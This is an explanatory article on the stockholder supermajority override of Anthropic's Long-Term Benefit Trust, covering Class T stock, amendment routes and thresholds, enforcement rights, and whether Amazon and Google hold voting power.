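# The stockholder supermajority override of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

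## What the trust does and what an override would undo

Anthropic is the artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Stockholders elect the board of directors at most companies, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of Anthropic, elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic created the trust so that someone other than investors would have power over the directors if safety and profit conflicted.

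Under the override, stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if enough of the stockholders' votes are in favour. How much protection the trust offers depends a good deal on who could gather those votes.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Such a company's founding charter, called a certificate of incorporation, names a public benefit that the company will pursue alongside profit. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

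The directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it registered its shares for sale to the public. The three have no fixed ranking, so directors may put the mission before profit in a particular decision, but they don't have to. A board that held back a lucrative model because it looked dangerous could defend that as a fair balance, and a board that released the same model might well be able to defend its decision the same way.

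Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement when it announced the trust in 2023. The law allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Stockholders can vote out a director at the next election if they think the director favours the mission too strongly, but the public has no similar way to punish a director who neglects it.

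### Class T stock and the board

Stockholders normally control a company through its board. They elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. Whoever controls more than half of the votes can replace the board, and the new board can replace the management.

Class T stock takes most of those elections away from the other stockholders. The trust holds all of it, which has been a single share since Anthropic combined the trust's shares at a rate of 1,000 to one on 17 September 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share has no expiry date and no claim on profits. It lets the trust elect and remove a group of directors who make up a majority of the board, but gives it no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

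The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the general stockholder vote elects the other three. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders has had a majority in that vote since the public offering of November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, based on the final prospectus).

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain company actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives two examples from the certificate in force before the offering: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, and in loops's reading, a trust that disliked such a plan would have to act through the directors it had elected. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor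 dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only notice, so the two descriptions are most consistent if the trust's directors do the blocking in a board vote.

### The trustees

A typical trust holds property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees mishandle it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows, in which the trustees serve an aim and there are no beneficiaries. The aim is the same as the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' returns with its mission and the interests of those it affects.

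Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023 that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their task, but the company can refuse on some grounds, such as the confidentiality of customers' data.

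The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, a majority of the trustees in office has appointed each new one, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. According to the lawyers' account, they must also consult the directors and the chief executive. Terms last one year so that the trustees regularly reconsider one another. Trustees can renew the terms without limit, and stockholders get no yearly vote on who stays.

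The trustees have no financial interest in the company's success. They hold no equity and take no share of profits, and the company pays them only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment. The four trustees are Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the 2023 group. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

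The trustees' independence from investors is thus better protected than their independence from the company, which picked the first trustees, has a right to be consulted about new ones and has now hired one away. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first group could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

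Trustees choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders, chiefly on the risks and social effects of AI. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do not approve model releases or decide what Claude will refuse to do. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than race to be first to market.

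### Supermajorities and blocking stakes

Stockholders decide most questions by a simple majority, which is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is a higher threshold, such as two thirds or three quarters. Any holder or group with enough votes to keep the others below that threshold has a blocking stake.

Suppose a company has 100 voting shares with one vote each. The founders hold 45, an investment fund holds 30 and the employees hold 25. Changing the charter takes 75% of all the votes, even if some holders don't vote. The founders and the employees together have 70 votes, which is enough to win an ordinary vote but not to change the charter without the fund. The founders and the fund together have exactly 75, so they can change it without the employees. Blocking a change takes more than 25% of the votes, so the employees would need one more of the 100 shares to do it.

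If the company then issues another 100 non-voting shares to a supplier, with the usual claim on profits, the supplier owns half of the company but has no influence on the result. The fund's stake falls from 30% to 15%, yet it still has 30% of the votes and can still block the change. Ownership stakes can therefore be a poor guide to who could pass or block a supermajority vote. This matters at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold large amounts of non-voting stock.

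### What an override could undo

Anthropic disclosed the override in its 2023 announcement of the trust. It called the provisions a "failsafe" and said it included them because the design was new. The company wanted a trust that would be hard to dismantle when the stakes were high, but thought its first attempt was unlikely to be right in every detail. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes. If they did not agree, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could make changes without their consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

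The lawyers, Morley and colleagues, justified the override somewhat differently, as a safeguard against the trustees' own actions and a protection for stockholders' interests. The same clause may serve both to repair an experiment and to defend investors against the trustees, but the two purposes suggest different occasions for using it. Repair would be needed when the trust was working badly, whereas investors could want protection when the trust was doing what Anthropic designed it to do, if that hurt their interests.

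In scope the provision is broad: Anthropic's phrase in 2023 was changes to "the Trust and its powers". Three things fall within that description.

- The right to elect directors. Stockholders could cut the number of seats that the trust fills, or take away all four.
- The trustees' tenure. Stockholders could alter the length of terms, the rules for removing a trustee or the rule that trustees choose their successors.
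- The trust itself. Stockholders could bring it to an end, after which there would be no trustees to hold the Class T share.

The middle item is easy to underrate because a supermajority that replaced the trustees, or changed how they are chosen, could decide who uses the trust's formal powers without removing any of them.

It also matters which document the stockholders would be changing. The certificate of incorporation creates the Class T stock and its right to elect directors. The trust agreement, a separate contract, governs the trustees. In early October 2026, the writer loops searched the certificate then in force and found no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shares. The writer concluded that the override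 had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Morley and colleagues, by contrast, had written in 2023 that the certificate, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all shared one set of amendment procedures. The trust agreement has since become public, so outsiders can read how it can be amended instead of inferring this from the certificate.

Commentators also disagree about how hard an override would be in practice. Stokel-Walker judged that any change to the structure would be very hard, since it would need substantial agreement from several parties. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same registration statement as showing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They can both be right, because several parties can agree more easily when they work at the same company than when they are strangers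 with opposed interests.

Even a successful override would leave Anthropic different from an ordinary corporation. A Reuters article that KSL ran as *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic had planned for the disappearance of its Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Ending the trust would, however, return Anthropic to the position it found inadequate in 2023, in which directors may weigh the public interest but no body with a duty to the mission can remove them if they do not.

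### Timeline

- 2021: Anthropic writes an early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its first large funding round.
- 2023: Anthropic creates the Class T stock and announces the trust and the override. The trust is to start with one of five directors and to elect a majority within four years.
- February 2026: The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors, ahead of that deadline. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigns in May. His seat is still empty on 7 October, when the trust's directors fill three of the six occupied seats.
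- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its registration statement. The trust agreement is Exhibit 99.1, one of 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, catalogued. Four days earlier the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz had still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.
- 18 November 2026: The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, declares the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) prices its shares at $83. Trading begins the next day.
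- 20 November 2026: The public offering closes, with 1.127 billion voting shares sold, according to Anthropic (2026). The co-founders' company now holds 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

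## The ways the trust agreement can be changed

In October 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The third way is the override, in which a supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone.

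### The routes described in 2023

These routes applied to amendments that could "materially alter the Trust or its rights". Correcting an address presumably would not qualify, while shortening the trustees' terms would. Other cases are less clear, such as Anthropic narrowing its duty to give the trustees information, which would leave them with the same votes but less information when voting. A dispute over an amendment could therefore begin with whether it was material.

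Consent here means the consent of the voting trustees, who choose directors. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow powers that keep the trust subject to Delaware law and courts. Morley and colleagues gave it no role in approving amendments.

The ordinary way to change the trust agreement is for the trustees and stockholders to agree on the change. The lawyers did not state how large the stockholders' vote must be in that case. They used the word "supermajority" only for the override, which suggests that stockholders need fewer votes when the trustees agree.

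The directors could approve changes to the trust agreement only for a limited time, probably because the trust's power over the board was due to grow. At first the trust elected only one director in five, so a board vote was a reasonable and much quicker substitute for asking the stockholders. Once the trust could elect most of the board, the trustees might have enlarged their own powers with the approval of directors they had appointed and could remove.

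Under the 2023 terms, that route closed in February 2026, when the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors. A vacancy in May left the trust's directors with only half of the occupied seats, but the route stayed closed because the test was whether the trust had the power to elect a majority.

Some features of the trust have changed since 2023 without weakening its power over the board. The board has grown from five seats to seven, and the number of seats the trust will eventually fill has grown from three to four. Class T stock had a very small financial claim in the lawyers' account but has none in the registration statement. Anthropic has been able to revise the design, and none of these revisions looks like an override.

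### The agreement as filed in October 2026

Besides the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1), Rijo lists a founder agreement (Exhibit 99.2) and five charter and bylaw documents. The prospectus section "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" explains the structure to investors.

Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so an override without the trustees' consent would still exist. That reading fits the creation of Class E stock, which gives employees votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". The 2023 description of a supermajority of stockholders could be read as a single count of all the votes, which may no longer be accurate.

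Under the 2023 design, the trustees and stockholders could change the trust by agreement, with no end date. Through the public offering, the co-founders' company now holds 50.1% of the general vote, and Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary Class A stock that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a stockholder vote, as Lichtenberg reported. If an agreed amendment needs only an ordinary majority, and if the founders' share counts towards it, the trustees and the co-founders could rewrite the trust without the support of any other stockholder.

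Changing the agreement with the trustees' consent gets less attention than the override, perhaps because an agreed change sounds harmless. It may be harmless if the trustees are independent of the founders. If they aren't, requiring their consent gives the public very little protection, and the change doesn't need a stockholder supermajority.

In their 2023 outline, Morley and colleagues did not describe who may propose an amendment, how much notice stockholders must receive or whether ending the trust has its own procedure. Exhibit 99.1 governs those points. Anthropic revised the registration statement before the offering, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day before the registration took effect. Readers relying on the October wording should check it against the later versions.

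The right to propose a change could matter as much as the threshold. An override would be hard to use if only the board could put it to a vote, since the trust elects most of the board. Under Delaware's general corporation law, stockholders can call a special meeting only if the certificate or the bylaws allow it. They can act in writing without a meeting unless the certificate forbids it, as listed companies' certificates often do. A group with enough votes for an override would therefore need the trust agreement or the company's own rules to give it a way to start one.

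Delaware law usually requires between 10 and 60 days' notice of a stockholders' meeting. Federal securities rules require a listed company that asks stockholders for their votes to send them a written account of each proposal and to report the results publicly within four business days of the meeting. While Anthropic was private and the trust agreement secret, its stockholders could have changed the agreement without outsiders learning of it, but a vote at a meeting would now be public before it took place.

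### Why the certificate matters as well

Stockholders who wanted to weaken the trust could try to change either the trust agreement or the certificate, but changing the certificate would be much harder.

Suppose they wanted to cut the trust's four board seats to one by amending the certificate. Delaware law sets out the steps.

1. The board adopts a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable.
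2. The stockholders approve it, by a majority of the votes unless the certificate sets a higher threshold.
3. If the amendment would harm the powers of one class of stock, the holders of that class vote on it separately.

The trust could stop such an amendment at the board, through the directors it had elected, and again in the class vote, where it holds the only Class T share. The board is the less reliable defence. loops noted in October 2026 that the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. With one of the trust's seats empty, the three directors it had not elected could have used that tie-break to pass a resolution against the votes of its three, but the trust would still have been able to block the amendment in the class vote.

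Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock is another way to remove the trust's power through the certificate. The right to elect a majority of the board would disappear with the class. If the share converted one for one, the trust would have one vote among billions.

Under the certificate that loops examined, conversion needed the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock, so it was not an override. But the trust gives its consent through its trustees, and the trust agreement determines who they are and what they may do. If a supermajority can rewrite that agreement without the trustees, it could replace them with people who favour the conversion, or oblige the current ones to approve it. The certificate's consent requirement would then be met even though the original trustees had refused. A supermajority could get around the class vote on an amendment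 in the same way.

This would also explain why the lawyers described one shared amendment process in 2023, while loops found no override in the certificate three years later. Or Anthropic may have removed an override from the certificate in between. It had certainly rewritten other parts, since loops mentions earlier versions with different rules on which matters needed the approval of a particular investor-elected director.

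Stockholders who had gained control of the trust agreement might replace the trustees rather than convert the trust's share. Conversion would still require supermajorities of the other classes, whereas new trustees could immediately use the share to remove the trust's directors and elect others. Replacing the trustees could therefore be easier than conversion, and also less conspicuous.

The finding about conversion applies to the certificate in force before the public offering. At that time, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one of the directors. Lichtenberg describes the listed company as having five classes of stock, A, E, F, N and T, and no preferred stock. A conversion rule that depended on the preferred holders' approval could not have carried over unchanged.

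Other contracts may limit the trust too. loops inferred from the certificate that the trust had signed a voting agreement, which was secret at the time, and thought it might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, changing that contract could alter the trust's actual power without any change to the certificate or the trust agreement. The shared amendment process of 2023 would cover such a change if the contract counted as one of the key agreements between the trust and the company.

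### Who can enforce the agreement

Delaware's purpose trust statute lets the trust agreement name who can enforce it. As Morley and colleagues described it, Anthropic's agreement named the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders.

Enforcing the trust means making the trustees follow its terms. For example, a stockholder group might sue if the trustees ignored the rules for appointing a successor or used the Class T share for their own purposes. It could not use the same right to rewrite the terms. The enforcement clause is therefore unlikely to be a second, hidden override, though a credible threat of a lawsuit could still affect how cautiously the trustees act.

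The holding period makes it harder for a hostile investor to buy a large stake and sue the trustees straight away. Investors who first bought shares in the public offering have held them only since November 2026, but some earlier investors may already have held theirs long enough.

The lawyers measured the stake needed to sue as a share of equity, which need not mean votes. If the filed agreement does the same, Amazon and Google could count their non-voting stock towards that stake, even though the stock gives them no say in a general stockholder vote. The founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E stock have votes but no economic rights, so they might not count.

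Stockholders have a separate right to sue the directors for failing to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. In a listed public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. The right to sue the directors does not give stockholders standing to enforce the trust agreement.

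While the agreement was secret, it was unclear whether the trustees themselves could sue. In their sentence on enforcement, the lawyers named the parties who could hold the trustees to their duties, so it is unsurprising that they did not list the trustees. They did not write that the trustees could not sue. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, quoted the sentence and added that the right belonged to the company and stockholders "rather than the Trustees", while expressing uncertainty about what this meant.

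A trustee can normally go to court to protect what the trust owns. This trust owns stock in Anthropic, and Delaware law lets a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide whether a director was validly elected or removed, or what the result of a stockholder vote was. The trust could also sue over a breach of its contracts with the company. The trustees would have these remedies unless they had agreed to limit them.

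### Contesting an override in court

The trustees' strongest arguments against an override would be procedural. They could argue that its supporters missed the threshold, counted stock that had no vote on the matter, or gave too little notice. They could also claim the amendment went beyond what the clause allows. A court can settle such questions by comparing what the stockholders did with the text of the agreement.

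An override would be much harder to defeat on the ground that it was bad for the mission. Morley and colleagues mentioned no requirement that stockholders have a good reason or show that the trustees had failed. If the filed clause has no such condition either, a court would have little basis for adding one. The trustees' belief that they were preventing a catastrophe would not by itself invalidate an otherwise valid vote.

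Timing could also decide the case. If an override replaced the trustees, the new trustees would control the trust's share and any lawsuit in its name, and they would have no reason to challenge the vote that appointed them. The old trustees would have to sue before the change took effect, or argue that it had never validly taken effect and that they were still in office.

The company might be better placed to sue, since it has its own right to enforce the agreement and the trust elects most of its board. The directors could use that right to challenge a defective override while they remained in office, but new trustees who took over the Class T share could replace them too. Stockholders who had opposed the change could still sue after the trustees and directors had gone, if they had held enough stock for long enough to meet the agreement's requirements.

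People outside the company would have no comparable claim. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented the trust in 2023 as a remedy for directors' lack of accountability to the public, yet the right to enforce the trust is also limited to the company and its stockholders. A state attorney general can usually act for the public to protect a charitable trust, but the Delaware statute that the lawyers cite covers noncharitable purpose trusts. A member of the public who thought an override unlawful would have to persuade the trustees, the company or a large enough group of stockholders to sue.

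## How large the supermajority must be

Anthropic gave no percentage when it announced the override in 2023. It referred only to "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders, and said the required size would increase as the trust gained power over the board. Morley and colleagues gave no figure either. A profile of the company's leaders in The Information, written when the trust controlled one of the board's five seats, called the supermajority "unspecified".

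The required percentage was missing, and so was the total it would be measured against. Anthropic had several kinds of stock, some without votes, so the same percentage could be easy or nearly impossible to reach, depending on which shares were counted.

### The thresholds in the certificate

The best-known figures come from Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch. Delaware keeps companies' certificates on public file but sells copies rather than posting them online. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported on 12 June that he had obtained the certificate and its past versions, and he quoted the relevant clause in full. The clause defines a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders had to reach to change the certificate's provisions on the trust.

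Until November 2025, stockholders could reach it in either of two ways.

- By groups: a majority of the voting common stock held by the founders, a majority of the Series A preferred stock (from Anthropic's first large funding round), and a majority of the votes of all other preferred stock entitled to vote generally. All three groups had to agree.
- By a single count: at least 75% of the votes of all stock entitled to vote generally.

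From November 2025 the same two ways remained, with different figures.

- By groups: at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock.
- By a single count: at least 85% of the votes of all stock entitled to vote generally.

Neither the "other preferred" group nor the single count included non-voting preferred stock. The single count also excluded any votes attached to the Class T stock, so the trust could not use its own stock to vote down a change. Both methods measured approval against outstanding stock (all shares held at the time), so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

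The first stage included a vote by groups that needed only three simple majorities, which people often leave out when they shorten the stage to "75% before November 2025". Common stock held by anyone other than the founders did not count in the vote by groups, so an early employee's shares mattered only in the single count. Outsiders could not be sure whose shares made up the founders' group, because the certificate took its definition of "Founders" from the voting agreement, which was secret at the time.

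### The directors' vote

The shorthand also omits that at least 75% of the directors had to approve an amendment to the Class T provisions, in addition to the stockholders' vote. The same two requirements applied to changing the amendment rules, so stockholders could not first lower the threshold by an ordinary vote and then use the lower one against the trust.

Those two requirements did not cover the separate article on who elects which directors, and Stein-Perlman at first suspected a loophole there. He later concluded that another clause protecting the Class T stock closed it. He had no legal training for the task and warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

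On a full board of five, 75% meant four votes. When the trust had elected only one director, the other four could have approved an amendment without that director. Once it had elected two, at least one of them would have had to agree, and once it had elected three, at least two.

If the rule survived the board's growth to seven seats, an amendment would need six votes on a full board, including at least three of the trust's four directors. While one of the trust's seats was empty, the chief executive could have used the tie-break to pass an ordinary resolution, but under the rule it would not have been enough to propose a change to the Class T stock.

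### When the higher thresholds took effect

The higher thresholds began in November 2025, one year after the certificate's Final Phase-In Date. A comment on Stein-Perlman's post quotes the definition of that date as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and the day eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. Stein-Perlman confirmed that the date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination in about March of that year. If Anthropic had raised money more slowly, the higher thresholds could have started as late as May 2028.

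On a related schedule, the trust was to gain the right to elect two of the five directors in July 2024 and three in November 2024. This schedule would let it elect a majority about fifteen months before it gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026.

It also changes when the trustees and directors lost their power to amend the trust agreement between themselves. If the certificate's schedule held, they lost it in November 2024, not in February 2026 as the later change to the board would suggest.

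The trust was slow to use these rights. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but the election of Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the trust's directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan. By then the higher thresholds had applied for about five months.

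### Why the denominator matters

A hypothetical company has 1,000 shares. The founders hold 300, the employees 100, the Series A investors 100 and later investors 200, all with one vote per share. A business partner holds the remaining 300, which have no votes.

The founders and both groups of investors want to change the trust, and the employees object. The coalition has 600 shares. Whether it reaches 85% depends on which stock the threshold covers.

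| Stock counted | Total shares | Coalition's shares | Coalition's percentage | 85% reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stock | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | No |
| Voting stock | 700 | 600 | 85.7% | Yes |
| Voting stock without the founders' shares | 400 | 300 | 75% | No |

Anthropic's certificate used a single count of voting stock, which included the founders' shares. Excluding non-voting stock made the threshold easier to reach because nobody had to persuade its holders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a press report that likewise says Amazon's and Google's votes would not count in any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules.

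Under the group thresholds in force before November 2025, a much smaller coalition could have changed the trust. In the imaginary company, it would have needed 151 of the founders' shares, 51 of the Series A shares and 101 of the later investors' shares, a total of 303 votes out of 700, or 43%.

Under the later thresholds, the smallest coalition would need 225 founders' shares, 50 Series A shares and 150 later investors' shares. It would have 425 votes, or 61%, still far below the 595 needed for 85%.

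A change could also pass the single count but fail the vote by groups. If everyone with a vote except the Series A investors supported it, the change would have 600 votes, or 85.7%, but one group would have refused.

Anyone who wanted to stop a change therefore had to be able to block both methods. When the threshold for the single count rose from 75% to 85%, the stake needed to block it fell from more than 25% of the votes to more than 15%. In the vote by groups, holders of half the founders' stock could block approval at first, and holders of just over a quarter could do so later. The founders together could always block the vote by groups, but they could block the single count only if they held a large enough share of all the votes.

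The company can also change the total number of votes by issuing stock. Suppose a coalition has 560 of the 700 votes, which is 80%. If the company sold 234 new voting shares to a buyer who agreed with the coalition, the two together would have 794 of 934 votes, just over 85%.

From July 2024, Anthropic's certificate offered some protection against this by requiring the company to warn the trust five days before any sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of all votes, so that the trust could step in. The sale in the example would involve only 25%, so it would not require a warning. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know how burdensome that would be for the company. The board may be a better safeguard. Under the September 2026 certificate, loops reported, the board could issue authorised stock by a simple majority, so the trust's directors could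 refuse to issue it if they held a majority.

Stein-Perlman tried to use real shareholdings instead of hypothetical ones, but concluded that there was not enough public information. Some Series C shares, from the 2023 funding round, carried votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held which. He had initially called the threshold "pretty low until November 2025", but after this attempt he tentatively judged it "super reasonable". Both judgements are weak evidence because he did not know who held the votes.

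### Whether these figures applied to the override

The published figures are for amending the certificate, and Stein-Perlman doubted that they applied to the override. He wrote that Anthropic's 2023 description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, and he suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

Two clauses in the certificate gave Stein-Perlman reason for doubt. One required the approval of 75% of the directors, which Anthropic's description of the override did not mention. The other seemed to forbid Anthropic from taking power away from the holder of the Class T stock as long as that stock existed. He distrusted his own reading of the second clause. But if it was right, the stockholder supermajority was an additional requirement for changes the trust had already accepted, and stockholders could not use it to bypass the trustees.

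Morley and colleagues described one amendment process for both documents, which suggests that the trust agreement used the same figures. The certificate's thresholds also rose after the phase-in, roughly as Anthropic had promised the override's would. The certificate's figures are therefore a reasonable estimate, though not proof, of what an override needed before the public offering.

### The documents of 2026

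The second-stage figures were still in the certificate in March 2025. Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, and loops gave no percentages for the supermajority then needed to convert the Class T share. The old figures may well have carried over, since the conversion rule is in the same numbered section as the threshold Stein-Perlman had quoted.

The three groups in the old formula could not all have survived the public offering, because two consisted of preferred stock, which the listed company does not have. A single count could have survived, but the same percentage would now mean something different.

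The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares exist. If an 85% threshold applied to the general vote, the founders' company would need about 70% of the Class A votes to make a change. At 75%, it would need about half of them. If the threshold left out the Class F share, a change would need 85% of the Class A votes.

According to Lichtenberg, if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. An 85% threshold in the general vote would then again require 85% of the Class A votes.

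The override may instead use a separate count of the founders' and employees' votes, as Mowshowitz's reading implies, but his summary gives no percentage for that count.

Exhibit 99.1 and the charter adopted for the offering contain the current terms and are the only definitive sources for today's threshold. In the table, "not public" means that Anthropic had not published the term at the time.

| Date in force | Document | Threshold | Denominator | Public since |
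|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2026 | Trust agreement | Not public; Anthropic described "sufficiently large supermajorities" | Not public; Anthropic referred to "the stockholders" | General description in 2023 |
| Until November 2025 | Certificate, vote by groups | Majority of each group | Founders' voting common stock; Series A preferred; other voting preferred | June 2024 |
| Until November 2025 | Certificate, single count | At least 75% | All stock with a general vote, excluding non-voting preferred and Class T | June 2024 |
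| From November 2025 | Certificate, vote by groups | At least 75%, 50% and 75% respectively | Founders' voting common stock; Series A preferred; other voting preferred | June 2024 |
| From November 2025 | Certificate, single count | At least 85% | All stock with a general vote, excluding non-voting preferred and Class T | June 2024 |
| September 2026 until the offering | Amended certificate, conversion of Class T | Supermajority plus the trust's consent; loops gives no percentage | Several classes of stock | October 2026, in loops's account |
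| Filed October 2026 | Trust agreement | See Exhibit 99.1 | See Exhibit 99.1; founders and employees, in Mowshowitz's reading | October 2026 |
| Since the offering | Charter | See the charter | See the charter; in a general vote, Class F has 50.1% and Class A 49.9% | Autumn 2026 |

### Whether the threshold has risen

The certificate up to 2025 broadly fits Anthropic's claim that the threshold would rise. Three of the four percentages went up in November of that year. The fourth, for the Series A group, changed from a majority to at least 50%, so exactly half became enough.

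The increase, however, came late and in a single step. The stockholders' threshold stayed the same while the trust went from one seat to the right to elect three of five directors. For another year after that, three simple majorities could still satisfy the stockholders' part of an amendment. The directors' vote followed the trust's power more closely, because each director the trust elected made it harder to reach 75% of the board without the trust's support. That protection covered the certificate and may never have applied to an override under the trust agreement.

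Comparing only the percentages before and after the offering could mislead. The old vote by groups required the consent of investors as well as founders. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees can now overrule the trust without outside investors, and a higher percentage of that narrower group could be easier to reach. In the imaginary company, 90% of the founders' and employees' shares is 360 votes, while 75% of all the voting stock is 525.

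## Whether large investors could reach the threshold before 2026

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, the same month Anthropic announced the trust and the override. Google was already an investor. In 2024, before Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate, AI Lab Watch warned that a few investors, perhaps these two, might control a large fraction of the shares, in which case profit-motivated investors could easily reach a supermajority.

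Both companies sell Claude through their cloud services and own part of Anthropic, so they would lose money if the trust's directors held back a successful model. Their power to respond as stockholders depended on how much of Anthropic they owned and whether their stock carried voting rights.

### What Amazon and Google had invested

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships in 2024 to decide whether they counted as mergers. Amazon had invested $4 billion by then, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It invested through two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor and has no stockholder's vote. Amazon's $4 billion was therefore mainly a claim on future stock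 at the time of the warning.

Amazon's total investment reached $8 billion in November 2024, but the company did not publish its percentage stake. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported estimates that the stake was in the "mid-to-high teens" and worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion, when Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion. Dividing the stake's estimated value by that valuation gives 14% to 17%, the lower end of the reported range. Some of the notes had become preferred stock by then.

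Google bought shares in Anthropic and also lent it money through convertible notes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes both but redacts the size of the stake. The figure became public in March 2025, when The New York Times obtained filings from an antitrust case against Google. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, had invested more than $3 billion and was due to lend another $750 million that September. Anthropic had submitted the filings, according to the passage of the Times article that Siegler quotes, so the 14% is more reliable than the estimates for Amazon.

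Investment grew quickly after that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, used the final prospectus to put total investment before the offering at about $18 billion for Amazon and $23 billion for Google. Google's percentage probably changed little, because Anthropic was also selling stock to others.

Anthropic and Google agreed on a 15% cap on Google's stake in 2023, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, but Lichtenberg describes this as a limit that Amazon chose not to waive, so it would give Anthropic little protection.

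| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested by September 2024 (Amazon) and March 2025 (Google) | $4 billion | More than $3 billion |
| Invested before the public offering | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Estimated stake, mid-2026 | 14% to 17% | About 14% |
| Cap | 12% for converting notes; Amazon can waive it | 15% |
| Votes on general matters | None | None |

### Whether their stock carried votes

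Several independent documents provide strong evidence that neither company could vote. In 2024 the CMA found that Google's shares were non-voting and that both companies' notes would convert only into non-voting stock. Court filings from 2025 showed that Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. The November 2026 prospectus lists all of both companies' shares as non-voting Class N stock.

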